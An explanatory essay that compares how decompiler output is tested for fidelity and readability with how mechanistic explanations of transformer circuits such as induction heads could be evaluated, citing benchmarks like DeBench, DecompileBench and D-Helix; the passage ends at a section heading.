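# Evaluating mechanistic explanations of neural networks the way decompiler output is evaluated

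## What decompilers and mechanistic explanations have in common

A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source-like code. Programmers write software in languages people can read, such as C, and a compiler translates it into instructions a processor can run. Someone who has only the instructions, such as an analyst with a suspected virus or a company that has lost the source of an old system, uses a decompiler to get readable code back. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, has a similar aim. Researchers start with a trained neural network, which is in effect a very long list of numbers, and try to work out the steps by which those numbers turn an input into an output. A description of these steps is called a mechanistic explanation.

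Engineers judge decompiled code by whether it behaves like the original program and whether a person can read it, and code that does well on one test often does badly on the other. A mechanistic explanation must also meet both standards. An explanation that reproduces all of a network's outputs but runs to millions of lines is of little use to a reader, and a clear explanation that misdescribes the network may be worse than none, since people may rely on it. Interpretability researchers could therefore borrow a good deal from how engineers test decompilers, if the two tasks are similar enough.

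### What compiling discards

Take one line of C from an invented payment program:

`account->balance -= account->price + account->fee;`

A compiler might turn it into three instructions: load the number stored 4 bytes past a certain address, add the number stored 8 bytes past it, and subtract the sum from the number stored 12 bytes past it. The words "price", "fee" and "balance" are gone, and so is any sign that the numbers belonged to an account. From these instructions a decompiler could produce

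`p->v12 -= p->v4 + p->v8;`

which does exactly what the original line did. It could equally well produce `p[3] -= p[1] + p[2];`, with the numbers as entries in a list instead of fields in a record, because both versions can compile to the same instructions.

Compiling a real program loses more than this. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists variable names, function names, comments and much of the type information (whether a value is a whole number, a piece of text, an address and so on). Loops and if-statements become jumps between instructions. A compiler that optimises for speed also rearranges the program, for instance by copying a function's body into each place that calls it. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review of decompilers built on language models, gives as a root of the difficulty that many different source programs can compile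 to the same machine code, so no decompiler can be sure of recovering the original text.

A decompiler can infer a value's type from how the program uses it. *Faultless* (2026), a paper on checking decompiled code, gives a simple example. If the program applies a bitwise "and" to a value, the value must be an integer, and if the program uses the value as an address, it must be a pointer, though determining what it points to requires further evidence. Classical decompilers, which work by fixed rules, leave visible signs of their unresolved guesses. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) lists placeholder types such as `undefined4`, invented names such as `uVar1`, raw memory offsets and many `goto` statements. Decompilers built on language models write more natural code, but that code may subtly change what the program does.

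*DeCompCert* (2026) describes a decompiler for programs produced by CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness. The decompiler guesses at types and structure, and a verified check then accepts or rejects the reconstruction. A wrong guess can lead to a rejection, but it cannot make an accepted reconstruction unsound. No check this strict exists for explanations of neural networks.

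### The parts of a transformer

Most mechanistic interpretability research concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, but later layers can read what earlier layers wrote there. If one leaves aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream at a given token after layer $L$ is

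$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $m_k$ is what that layer's MLP adds.

Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head computes two vectors, a query and a key. When the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the head carries information forward from that earlier position, and researchers say that it "attends" there. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next.

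Training fixes the parameters, or weights, of all these parts. The numbers that flow through them on a particular input are the activations.

### One mechanistic explanation: the induction head

Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", many language models raise the probability of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces this to a rule written as [A][B] … [A] → [B], which means that if B followed A earlier in the text, the model predicts B after the next A. The rule also works for random tokens, so a memorised table of common word pairs cannot explain it.

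*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) traces how an induction head helps a model continue the sequence "a b c a b" with "c". In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and records that token in the residual stream. The position of "c" then holds both its own token and the fact that "b" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "b" produces a query that matches "preceded by b", so it attends to "c" and copies it to the output, which raises the logit of "c". Ordinary attention heads come to work this way during training, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The mechanism needs two layers because the position of "c" and the final "b" have no information in common at the start.

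The previous-token head, the induction head and the connection between them form a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The mark "preceded by b" is an example of a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of some concept and makes a causal difference to it. In the simplest case the structure is a direction, and a larger value along it means more of the concept. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts.

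Testing the causal half of that definition requires an intervention, usually ablation, which means replacing a component's signal with another value to see what depends on it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports such a test on small open models, including pythia-70m. Setting the output of that model's strongest induction head to zero changed a score for completing repeated patterns by 1.41, and setting the MLP in the same layer to zero changed it by 2.16. The head is therefore part of the cause, but the experiment doesn't show that it is the whole cause.

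The replacement value also matters. In a model with a known induction circuit, Fittschen and colleagues set the output of the first layer's MLP to zero. The previous-token head's attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and the induction head's score fell from 0.70 to 0.03. When they instead replaced the output with its average over ordinary text, the two figures were 1.00 and 0.80. The heads therefore needed only a constant from the MLP, which the two-head explanation of the circuit omits. Copying still got somewhat worse under the average, so the MLP had some further use, but someone who had tried only zeros could easily have credited it with a much more elaborate role.

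### Olah's correspondences and Nanda's notes

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have long compared their work to reverse engineering software. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) lists correspondences between the two.

| Ordinary computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
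| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah emphasizes the last row most. A network accepts so many possible inputs that nobody could understand it by going through them, and the same is true of most software. Programmers can still understand software because code is a short description of what happens on all those inputs. But a statement such as `y = x + 5` means nothing to a reader who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for. A reverse engineer must first divide memory into variables and then work out what each holds. Similarly, a weight in a network describes how one activation affects another, so it makes sense only to someone who understands both activations. On this view, finding features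 is arguably the field's central task, and it comes before describing algorithms.

The comparison also applies to working methods. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda wrote up a conversation with Itay Yona, an experienced reverse engineer. Yona told Nanda, who had assumed otherwise, that reverse engineers rarely try to turn a whole program back into source code, and that doing so would be a massive waste of time. They run the program on many inputs, form guesses about how it works and look for the small part that matters to them. For example, to find the serial-number check in Photoshop, one can set the program to pause at every instruction that opens a pop-up window, enter a wrong number and see where it pauses. Experts also recognize telltale patterns, such as a block of code that receives image data and does a lot of floating-point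 multiplication, which is probably decompressing an image.

Nanda found much of this familiar, including the split between static analysis (reading the code, or the weights) and dynamic analysis (watching the code or the network run on inputs). One large difference, according to the notes, is that software mostly represents its inputs in standard formats that an engineer already knows, while finding out how a network represents anything takes a lot of work.

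Reverse engineers and interpretability researchers usually study one part of a program or network, so they should test an explanation of one behaviour on that behaviour, over a stated range of inputs. The induction-head explanation doesn't apply to "The capital of France is", where nothing repeats. Marking it down for missing "Paris" would be like marking down a decompiled password check for leaving out the code that draws windows. Likewise, a high score on repeated random tokens is no evidence that the explanation covers ordinary prose.

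### Where the comparison breaks down

Olah reasonably listed no counterpart to source code or the compiler. Training produces a network's weights somewhat as compiling produces a binary, but training does not translate a source text. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

This removes the most common test of machine-learning decompilers, which is to compile a program whose source is available, decompile the result and compare the output with the original source. Of the 116 machine-learning methods that Shimane and colleagues examined, the claims for 89 rest on matching of this general kind, against a reference answer. An ordinary trained network has no reference answer, and its weights cannot serve as one. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, leaves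 the model's behaviour unchanged, so models with different weights can behave identically. Fittschen and colleagues trained three models from the same random starting weights, varying among other things the order of the data, and found that the three had no induction head in the same place. An explanation that named particular heads would be right about one of these models and wrong about the other two, even if all three ran the same algorithm. The obvious substitute is to build test networks from known programs, so that there is a source to compare against.

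Names are also lost. A decompiler prints a placeholder such as `uVar1` where the programmer wrote a variable name. A neural network's feature, however, may never have had a human name, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that networks may use concepts people have no words for.

Worse, the network may have no short, readable account at all. An analyst with a binary can usually assume that someone once wrote the program in a readable form. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) tests how far a similar assumption holds for small transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Huang and colleagues translated each trained network into a RASP-like program, removed the parts that made little difference to the output, and replaced what was left with simple named operations where they could.

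The method recovered short programs from models that could handle inputs longer than any in training on eight algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting. One of the programs, for copying a string without repeated tokens, uses the same algorithm as an induction head. The method failed on models that could not handle longer inputs. On a second set of tasks, based on simple formal languages, it succeeded for 9 of the 14 languages on which the models generalised. Huang and colleagues take the failures on non-generalising models as a sign that those models contain no short program to find. That is plausible, but the method also failed for five languages on which the models did generalise, so a failed decompilation is weak evidence that a network is inexplicable. It does mean that interpretability researchers, unlike reverse engineers, cannot count on there being a readable original.

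The same experiments show that exactness is harder to achieve in networks than in code. Two pieces of code either return the same value or don't, and for some programs a tool like *DeCompCert* can prove that they always will. A network computes with continuous quantities, and many components each contribute a little. Even being an "induction head" is a matter of degree. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of heads with a clear group near the top, and Fittschen and colleagues set their threshold at a score of 0.3, where chance is about 0.008. By that threshold, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, so the copying routine in those models is spread over many heads.

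Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer of a certain type has an exactly equivalent program, provided that its layer normalisation behaves linearly. For a four-layer model trained to find the most frequent character in a string, that program has 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to 3. But they count a pruned program as faithful if it gives the same predictions as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs, and nobody would call a decompiled sorting routine equivalent to the original if it went wrong one time in ten. Decompiler engineers test their output by running both versions on the same inputs, and the same test works for networks because the original network is available to run. The result, however, has to be a distance or a rate of agreement instead of a pass or fail, and evaluators have to justify the threshold they choose.

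Of the tests used on decompilers, recompilation carries over worst to mechanistic explanations. A standard compiler either compiles decompiled C or reports errors, but no standard compiler can turn the sentence "this head copies whatever followed the last occurrence of the current token" into weights. Some special cases come close. Tracr, which Huang and colleagues mention, compiles RASP programs into transformers, and the programs they extract themselves can be run without changes.

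Fittschen and colleagues went further and wrote an induction circuit by hand into an otherwise random model. After training on 30 million words, this model reached a perplexity of 70.5 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better), compared with 70.9 for a model that inherited its weights from an English-trained donor and 88.4 for one that started from random weights. Turning an explanation back into weights worked strikingly well here, but the test falls short of recompilation because the hand-built circuit relied on statistics measured on the donor and the models were compared only after further training. The comparison shows that the circuit is as good a starting point as the donor, but not that the circuit alone would reproduce the donor's outputs.

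For most explanations, the practical substitute for compiling is to write the explanation as code or to run the proposed circuit inside the original network with everything else ablated. Both require decisions that a compiler would make automatically, and those decisions can affect the score.

One can test decompiled code by asking readers questions about it. The same kind of test works for mechanistic explanations with little change, because the people who have to understand them are much like the people who have to understand decompiled code.

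### Four separate questions

A single word such as "faithful" or "interpretable" can cover several different achievements, so it helps to assess them separately. One is whether the explanation can be run. Engineers call decompiled code recompilable when a compiler can turn it back into a working program, and an explanation needs a comparable form before anyone can compare its outputs with the network's. Another is behavioural fidelity, which is how closely an explanation, when run, reproduces the original's outputs, including its mistakes. If a network adds numbers badly, an explanation of it should make the same errors on the same inputs.

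Mechanistic fidelity is whether a decompiled program or an explanation works the same way inside as the original. This matters more for networks than for software. A classical decompiler derives its output from the program's instructions, so the steps of the output tend to follow the steps of the program, whereas a researcher can arrive at an explanation of a network by watching its behaviour and guessing. Suppose someone proposed that a model keeps a table of every pair of neighbouring tokens seen so far and looks up the current token in it. On repeated random sequences with no ambiguous repeats, that account would predict the same next token as the induction circuit. But the model has no such table, so nobody could change its behaviour by editing one.

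Decompiler output and mechanistic explanations can both be judged by whether people can use them. Readability, which is scored on the explanation itself (by its length or naming, for example), is worth separating from comprehension, which is what people can correctly answer or do after reading it. Even a complete and correct account can be too hard to use. Elhage and colleagues worked out one-layer transformers without MLPs so fully that they wrote, "There's no longer any algorithmic mystery." But they compare the result to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, and add that without further summarising it contains far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

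## How decompilers are scored, and how readable output can be wrong

Decompiler researchers have tests for all four questions, though few studies report results on every one. Their fidelity tests range from checking whether a compiler accepts the code to checking whether the code compiles back to the same machine instructions, and output can pass an easy test and fail a harder one. Methods for scoring readability vary just as much, because researchers disagree about what makes code readable.

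### Fidelity tests, from weakest to strongest

Compilation is the easiest test to pass. A compiler rejects code with broken syntax or undeclared variables, but it does not check whether the code does the right thing. Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DecompileBench*, had several language models improve the output of Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler. Where Hex-Rays had left an incomplete call to the function `xmlSAX2ErrMemory`, GPT-4o-mini wrote a call to `handle_xml_memory_error`, which did not exist. The compiler issued a warning rather than an error because it was building a shared library, which may rely on functions defined elsewhere. The code therefore counted as recompilable but failed when it ran.

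Linking is a stricter test than compiling, because a linker joins compiled files into a complete program and needs a definition of every function and variable they mention. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five decompilers and found that about 10 per cent of the outputs compiled but would not link, even after automatic repair. For ARM64 processors, the share was about 30 per cent. Programs for these processors often build an address from a pair of instructions, and the decompilers left the pair as arithmetic instead of recovering the name of whatever is at that address.

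Raw decompiler output fails both tests so often that many researchers repair it before testing anything else. *D-Helix* (Zou, Khan and colleagues, 2024) found that the Clang compiler accepted only 24.9 per cent of the functions produced by Ghidra, a free decompiler. The figure rose to 72.4 per cent after a program used the compiler's error messages to patch the code, retrying up to ten times. Liu and colleagues used language models to make the repairs and allowed them 50 attempts.

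Repair lets researchers test code that would otherwise be excluded because of a missing declaration, but it also changes the code being tested. If the repair program in *D-Helix* cannot find the real type and value of an undefined variable, it supplies default ones, which can introduce new errors. Results also vary with the repairer. Given the same decompiled code in Liu and colleagues' experiment, one language model turned 62.8 per cent of the outputs into working programs and another only 35.8 per cent.

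Some failures to compile have little to do with decompilation. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) describes an exporter that makes Ghidra print the declarations already in its database. The exporter left the decompiled functions themselves unchanged, but on one set of optimised functions it raised the share that compiled from 39.5 to 92.8 per cent and the share that passed tests from 34.2 to 80.3 per cent.

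Once decompiled code runs, researchers can compare its results with the original's on a set of test inputs. Shypula and colleagues do this with ExeBench, a collection of C functions from open-source projects that comes with test cases. Passing shows only that the results match on those inputs. Bi, Fang and colleagues (2026) add in *Echo* that real-world binaries generally come with no such tests and may be dangerous to run if they are malware.

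Watching a program while it runs can expose errors that don't appear in its final output. Liu and colleagues record the contents of the processor's registers whenever a function starts or finishes. Gao and colleagues swap one decompiled function into the full original program, run the program on a stored set of inputs and compare branch coverage. Every `if`, `for` and `while` condition must come out true and false the same number of times as in the original. A wrong value that changes the result of any later condition will show up in these counts. But a function that prints the wrong number without affecting a condition will pass, although comparing outputs would catch it.

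All of these tests depend on particular inputs, whereas symbolic equivalence checking tries to cover every input at once. In a small example from Zou and colleagues, one version of a function returns 1 if its argument is 7 or 15, and 0 otherwise. Another returns 1 if the argument matches 7 in every bit except possibly the fourth from the right. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 15 is 1111, so the two conditions are the same. *D-Helix* turns each version into a formula and has a solver search for an argument on which the results differ. Here the solver shows that no such argument exists, which proves that the versions agree.

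*D-Helix* makes compromises to handle realistic functions. When time runs short, it stops following a loop after two iterations. It also replaces every call to an outside function with a made-up formula. It compares only return values, so a function that returns the right value but writes the wrong data to memory can pass.

The strictest test is to recompile the code and check whether this produces the same machine instructions as the original. Engineers call this matching decompilation, and video-game enthusiasts have long used it to reconstruct the lost source code of classic games. Checking for a match requires no test inputs. A match is evidence of mechanistic as well as behavioural fidelity, because the recompiled program goes through the same steps as the original. Bi and colleagues relax the test slightly by replacing addresses with symbols, since addresses depend on where things sit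 in the file.

A failure to match proves much less. Some mismatches that Bi and colleagues list need not affect behaviour, such as keeping a value in a different register or reserving 2,080 bytes of memory instead of 2,088. A match also requires a suitable compiler and settings, so their system, Echo, searches 29 compiler versions and 29 sets of options.

A match also doesn't make code readable. C lets programmers embed raw machine instructions in a function, so a decompiler could match perfectly by copying the original instructions without explaining them. Echo discards any candidate that contains embedded instructions.

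### What readability scores measure

Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, review 66 studies and list many ways of scoring readability. The simplest count things: lines of code, variables, type conversions, or `goto` statements, which make the program jump to another line and can force a reader to trace its path by hand. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so a function without branches scores 1 and each simple `if` or loop adds one. These measures are cheap and repeatable, but none of them takes account of whether the code is right. A common measure of compactness is

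$$1 - \frac{\text{lines of decompiled code}}{\text{lines of assembly code}}$$

and a decompiler that left out a necessary line would raise its score.

The Relative Readability Index (R2I) combines 31 features of the code's structure into a score between 0 and 1. Its designers based each feature's weight partly on surveys of reverse engineers, and the scores correlate with human judgements. Abusabha and Hwang warn that the weights reflect the preferences of the people surveyed, which may not suit readers with other skills or tasks.

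Some researchers instead measure how close the output is to the original source. They may count the character changes needed to turn one text into the other (the edit distance), or compare the two control-flow graphs, which map the possible paths through a function and ignore names. Similarity is an imperfect measure of readability, since the original may be badly written. It is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since replacing `int` with `unsigned int` adds only nine characters but can change what a program does.

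Language models now do much of the grading. Liu and colleagues had three models score each output from 1 to 10 on 18 criteria. The models mostly ranked the decompilers alike, but the study did not compare them with human raters. Gao and colleagues had one model compare outputs in pairs on 12 criteria, then converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as used in chess. On 30 samples, their model agreed well with expert raters (Cohen's kappa was 0.778, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Other researchers have tested human readers by giving them tasks and checking their answers.

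In both studies the judge sees the original source, which an analyst does not have, so the judge can mark down a wrong type that an analyst would accept. The scores also measure more than how easy the code is to read, because both sets of criteria include correctness. Liu and colleagues' rubric covers the precision of types and whether the code is fit to build, and Gao and colleagues' criteria include whether the code recovers the function's core purpose.

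A single score also does little to help anyone fix a decompiler. *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) classifies the defects found in the output of four decompilers. Abusabha and Hwang count 15 main categories and 52 subcategories in the taxonomy. It includes errors of behaviour, such as a function that returns the wrong thing, and defects that only make the code harder to read, such as redundant expressions. It also separates defects that better analysis could fix from those that depend on outside knowledge, such as the names of variables.

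### A tidy function that returns the wrong answer

Liu and colleagues motivate their benchmark, DeBench, with a function named `nested_if_deep`. It takes five signed integers, `a` to `e`, and checks in turn whether each is greater than zero. It returns the zero-based position of the first one that is not, or 5 if all are positive.

Angr, an open-source tool for analysing binaries, turned this into a neat chain of `if` and `else if` statements, which is arguably easier to follow than the deeply nested original. But it declared all five inputs as `unsigned int` instead of `int`. Ghidra kept the signed type and produced much uglier code. Its version has an extra variable, a condition that also changes a value, and this line to deal with `e`:

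`return (0 < e) + 4;`

In C, a comparison evaluates to 1 if true and 0 if false, so this line returns 5 when `e` is positive and 4 otherwise.

Suppose `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` are all 1 and `e` is −7. The original function passes the first four numbers, stops at the fifth and returns 4. Ghidra's version reaches the line above, where `0 < -7` is false, and returns 0 + 4 = 4. Angr's version reads the 32 bits of `e` as an unsigned number, which turns −7 into 4,294,967,289. That is greater than zero, so all five checks succeed and the function returns 5.

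The two versions agree whenever no input is negative. Both would pass a test suite of positive numbers, and an analyst who tried a few examples would have no reason to doubt Angr's version. Angr gives the type as `unsigned int`, which looks certain, whereas a placeholder such as `undefined4` would have shown that the type was a guess.

Compilation had not erased the signedness either, because processors use different instructions for signed and unsigned comparisons. Ghidra used this evidence from the binary.

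### DeBench: from readable to working code

DeBench contains 240 small C and C++ functions, each testing one feature, such as recursion or a chain of pointers. Liu and colleagues grouped them by topic into eight source files. They compiled each file with two compilers (GCC and Clang), at five optimisation levels, with and without debug symbols, and for four types of processor, which gives 8 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 640 binaries. They then ran five decompilers on every binary, repaired the output with a language model, and compared what the rebuilt programs and the originals printed.

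The table shows the results with GLM-4.7, one of the repair models. The readability scores are averages over the three judges, and the other columns are counts out of 640.

| Decompiler | Readability (out of 10) | Rebuilt as a working program | At least some output correct | All output correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | 5.7 | 445 | 132 | 15 |
| Ghidra | 5.5 | 470 | 107 | 5 |
| BinaryAI | 5.0 | 385 | 57 | 1 |
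| RetDec | 4.5 | 339 | 5 | 0 |
| Angr | 4.4 | 306 | 28 | 3 |

Even IDA, the best tool overall, produced 445 programs that could run but only 132 that gave any correct results. The last column is stricter than it looks, because each binary contains between 12 and 48 test functions and a single wrong result disqualifies it. The paper's headline figure, 1.2 per cent of rebuilt programs matching exactly, is an average over all five tools. IDA's figure is 3.4 per cent.

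Liu and colleagues examined 60 of the failures by hand and found that wrong types were the most common cause, as in `nested_if_deep`. Every program built on C++ classes failed.

Agreement between individual function calls was a poor guide to whether the whole program worked. Among the calls that could be compared between the original and rebuilt programs, Angr's had matching inputs and outputs 91.3 per cent of the time, the highest rate of the five decompilers. Yet only 28 of its programs printed anything correct. The comparison leaves out calls that never happened or had no recognisable counterpart, so a badly broken program can still score well on the few that remain.

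### When readability and correctness go together

The five tools rank in almost the same order in every column of the table. Ghidra overtakes IDA on rebuilding and Angr overtakes RetDec on correct output, but the same tools lead and trail throughout. If readable code were generally less faithful, the order should reverse in at least one column.

The most likely explanation is that the tools differ mainly in how well they analyse a binary. A decompiler that works out the correct types will produce code that is easier to read, needs less repair and behaves more like the original. Debug symbols, which record the types and names from the source, have a similar effect. They raised IDA's readability score by 0.64 points, mostly through better types, and across all the tools they raised the share of rebuilt programs with some correct output from 15.9 to 19.1 per cent. Part of the agreement between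 the scores, however, comes from the rubric, which counts correct types towards readability.

Decompiled code was most readable when the compiler had done no optimisation (`-O0`) and least readable after the most aggressive optimisation (`-O3`). However, the rebuilt programs were more likely to have some correct output at `-O3`. The share was 8.6 per cent at `-O0`, while for `-O3` the paper gives 24.8 per cent in one place and 16.0 per cent in another.

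Liu and colleagues do not test why this happens. One possibility is that an optimising compiler works out the results of some test functions in advance and stores only the answers, which would leave a decompiler less to get wrong. If so, the pattern may not hold for larger programs.

The choice of compiler greatly affected correctness but barely affected readability. Some correct output came from 26.5 per cent of the rebuilt programs when the original was compiled with Clang, compared with 10.2 per cent when it was compiled with GCC. Readability scores for the two compilers differed by less than a quarter of a point on every part of the rubric.

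A decompiler whose output is more readable than its rivals' is probably more accurate too, but a readable function may still be inaccurate. Readability and accuracy conflict when the exact expression is awkward, such as `(0 < e) + 4`, and a more natural one might change the meaning. Language models nearly always write the more natural one.

### What "52.2% lower" compares

Gao and colleagues tested this kind of decompiler on much more realistic code, using 23,400 functions from 130 open-source projects. They compared six traditional decompilers with six approaches that use language models. According to their abstract, the language models produced more understandable code than commercial tools "despite 52.2% lower functionality correctness".

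That figure describes one pair of tools. Averaged over five optimisation levels, 41.8 per cent of the functions from Hex-Rays compiled and reproduced the original branch coverage. For MLM, a language model specialised in decompilation, the figure was 20.0 per cent, which is 52.2 per cent lower in relative terms, though MLM had a much better readability rating than Hex-Rays, 1581 against 1162. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, which worked from the output of Hex-Rays and reached 34.6 per cent, a relative drop of only 17.2 per cent. LLM4Decompile, another specialised model, reached 16.4 per cent.

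Much of MLM's deficit comes from code that would not compile. Only 31.9 per cent of its functions compiled, against 58.3 per cent for Hex-Rays, and Gao and colleagues did not try to repair the rest. Among the functions that compiled, about 63 per cent of MLM's and 72 per cent of Hex-Rays's reproduced the branch coverage. This comparison is rough because the two sets of functions differ, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from faults a compiler catches, such as invented types and header files, rather than from subtle errors of logic.

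Readable output can contain subtle errors. Shypula and colleagues give the example of a function that looks for two whole numbers whose product is a given number. LLM4Decompile's version is short and easy to read, but it leaves out the check that the product is correct. Given 10, the original returns 5 and 2, while LLM4Decompile's version returns 3 and 3. Given 12, both return 4 and 3. Ghidra's version is correct but hard to read.

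### Checking a language model against a compiler

Decaf, a system by Shypula and colleagues, deals with such errors by having a language model write 32 versions of each function and then choosing one. It discards any that do not compile. If one of the rest compiles to the same bytes as the original, Decaf picks it. Otherwise a second language model compares each remaining version's machine code with the original's and picks the most likely match.

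On optimised functions from ExeBench, a single answer passed the tests 59.1 per cent of the time, while the chosen answer passed 83.9 per cent of the time. Of the chosen answers, 70.9 per cent matched the original byte for byte. The best earlier model in the comparison passed 26.0 per cent of the time.

Choosing for fidelity also brought the code closer to the original source, reducing the edit distance from 59.2 to 55.5 per cent of the text's length. This makes sense if similar machine code tends to come from similar source code. Ghidra, even with the new exporter, passed 80.3 per cent of the tests with an edit distance of 70.7 per cent. On this benchmark, the language model's output was slightly more often correct than Ghidra's and much closer to the source.

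When Decaf chose its output by byte similarity alone, the code was a little closer to the source but passed 81.1 per cent of the tests instead of 83.9. The method also relies on knowing which compiler built the original. Using Clang instead of GCC lowered the pass rate to 70.5 per cent.

Echo also recompiles a language model's answers, but it uses the remaining differences from the original as clues for correcting them. In one example, the original function tested whether numbers were divisible by 11 or 13, but the model's version tested for 3 or 5. Nothing about the model's code looked wrong, and when recompiled it differed from the original in only two places, both involving constants that the compiler had derived from the divisors. A reasoning model can work backwards from those constants to the correct divisors.

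Bi and colleagues report that Echo found 2.43 times as many exact matches as the best alternative, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6. On 62 functions from Mirai, a real piece of malware, Echo matched 35.5 per cent, while GPT-5.6 matched 12.9 per cent with up to 20 attempts per function. The control flow in Echo's output was also closer to the original source than that of any other system tested.

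However, control-flow similarity doesn't depend on names, and Bi and colleagues trained Echo on code with the names removed. Its output has names like `func0` and `v1`, so it lacks one of the main things that make a language model's code pleasant to read. A byte-for-byte match can't supply meaningful names or expose misleading ones, because the instructions don't contain names.

### Is the trade-off essential?

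Zou and colleagues blame engineers' distrust of decompilers on an "essential trade-off between code readability and semantic accuracy". They argue that the rules of thumb decompilers use to fill in lost information make the code more readable but are sometimes wrong. They count 151 such rules in Ghidra and 41 in Angr. Of 15 decompilers they surveyed, only three came with any claim to preserve the program's meaning.

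*D-Helix* could analyse only about 52,500 of roughly 93,000 functions decompiled by Ghidra and Angr. It found 4,515 wrongly decompiled functions, or about 9 per cent of those it analysed. The true rate could be higher, since functions the tool could not repair may well contain more mistakes, or lower, since the repair step introduces some errors of its own.

These results show that decompilers make many mistakes, but not that readability requires those mistakes. Zou and colleagues identified 25 distinct bugs, 17 of them new, and developers had already resolved 10 of the new ones. For seven bugs, switching particular rules on or off was enough to correct the output. *Bin2Wrong* (2025), a later system for testing decompilers, found 48 more bugs and prompted a major redesign of the commercial decompiler Binary Ninja. Giving up readability would not make a decompiler accurate either, since Zou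 and colleagues say the output may be thoroughly wrong with none of the rules switched on.

Lost information doesn't explain errors of behaviour. If compilation has truly erased a distinction, both possibilities compile to the same instructions, as with the record and the list in the payment program. A wrong guess may then mislead a reader, but it doesn't change what the program does. Errors of behaviour arise when the evidence is in the binary and the tool misreads it, as Angr did with the signed numbers. Reading all the evidence correctly may take more analysis than a decompiler can manage, so the trade-off is real for any given tool, but better tools can reduce it because it comes from the limits of their analysis.

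### The dispute over goto

Researchers can also create a conflict by choosing the wrong measure of readability, as happened with `goto`. In 2013 Schwartz, Lee and colleagues presented the Phoenix decompiler in *Native x86 Decompilation using Semantics-Preserving Structural Analysis and Iterative Control-Flow Structuring*. Phoenix recovered loops and if-statements where it could and inserted a `goto` where it needed one to preserve the program's behaviour. The number of `goto` statements in the output served as a measure of how much structure Phoenix had failed to recover.

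Two years later, Khaled Yakdan and colleagues introduced DREAM in the paper *No More Gotos*. As Shypula and colleagues explain, the paper showed that a decompiler could avoid some of these goto statements by duplicating code.

Suppose a function opens a file, reserves some memory and reads some data, and must close the file if any step fails. C programmers often write the closing code once, at the end, and use `goto` to reach it from each point of failure. A decompiler can remove the jumps by copying the closing code to each of those points. The program still behaves correctly and the `goto` count falls to zero. But the function is longer, and a reader has to compare several copies of code the programmer wrote once.

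Basque, Bajaj and colleagues objected to this approach in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C* (2024). They argue that a decompiler should get as close as possible to the original source, so it should remove only spurious `goto` statements, the ones the programmer did not write. Ghidra's version of the function that looks for two factors contains a spurious `goto` where the original had `break`. The compiler's transformations introduce many spurious `goto` statements, so their algorithm, SAILR, recognises and reverses those transformations. They measure success by the edit distance between the control-flow graphs of the output and the source.

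The two measures can conflict on the same output. Version 6.1 of the Linux kernel contains 3,754 `goto` statements. A decompiler that recovered the source perfectly would keep all of them, but a perfect `goto` count would require rewriting them.

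## Turn the explanation into something that runs

A decompiler produces code, but most explanations of neural networks start as sentences and diagrams. An evaluator has to turn these into something that runs before scoring their behavioural fidelity, because sentences and diagrams have no outputs to compare with the network's.

To run the explanation "this head copies whatever followed the last occurrence of the current token", a programmer must decide what happens if the token has not occurred before, how much the head raises the copied token's logit, and what the rest of the network does. Two programmers could choose differently and get different fidelity scores, so a score applies only to one runnable version of an explanation.

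Some of these choices can inflate the score, just as repairs and embedded machine instructions can inflate the score of decompiled code. Researchers fit parts of the explanation to the network's behaviour, which is a kind of repair, and they copy in parts of the network that nobody has explained. A high score means little until one knows how much of it comes from the fitted and copied parts.

### Running a circuit inside its own network

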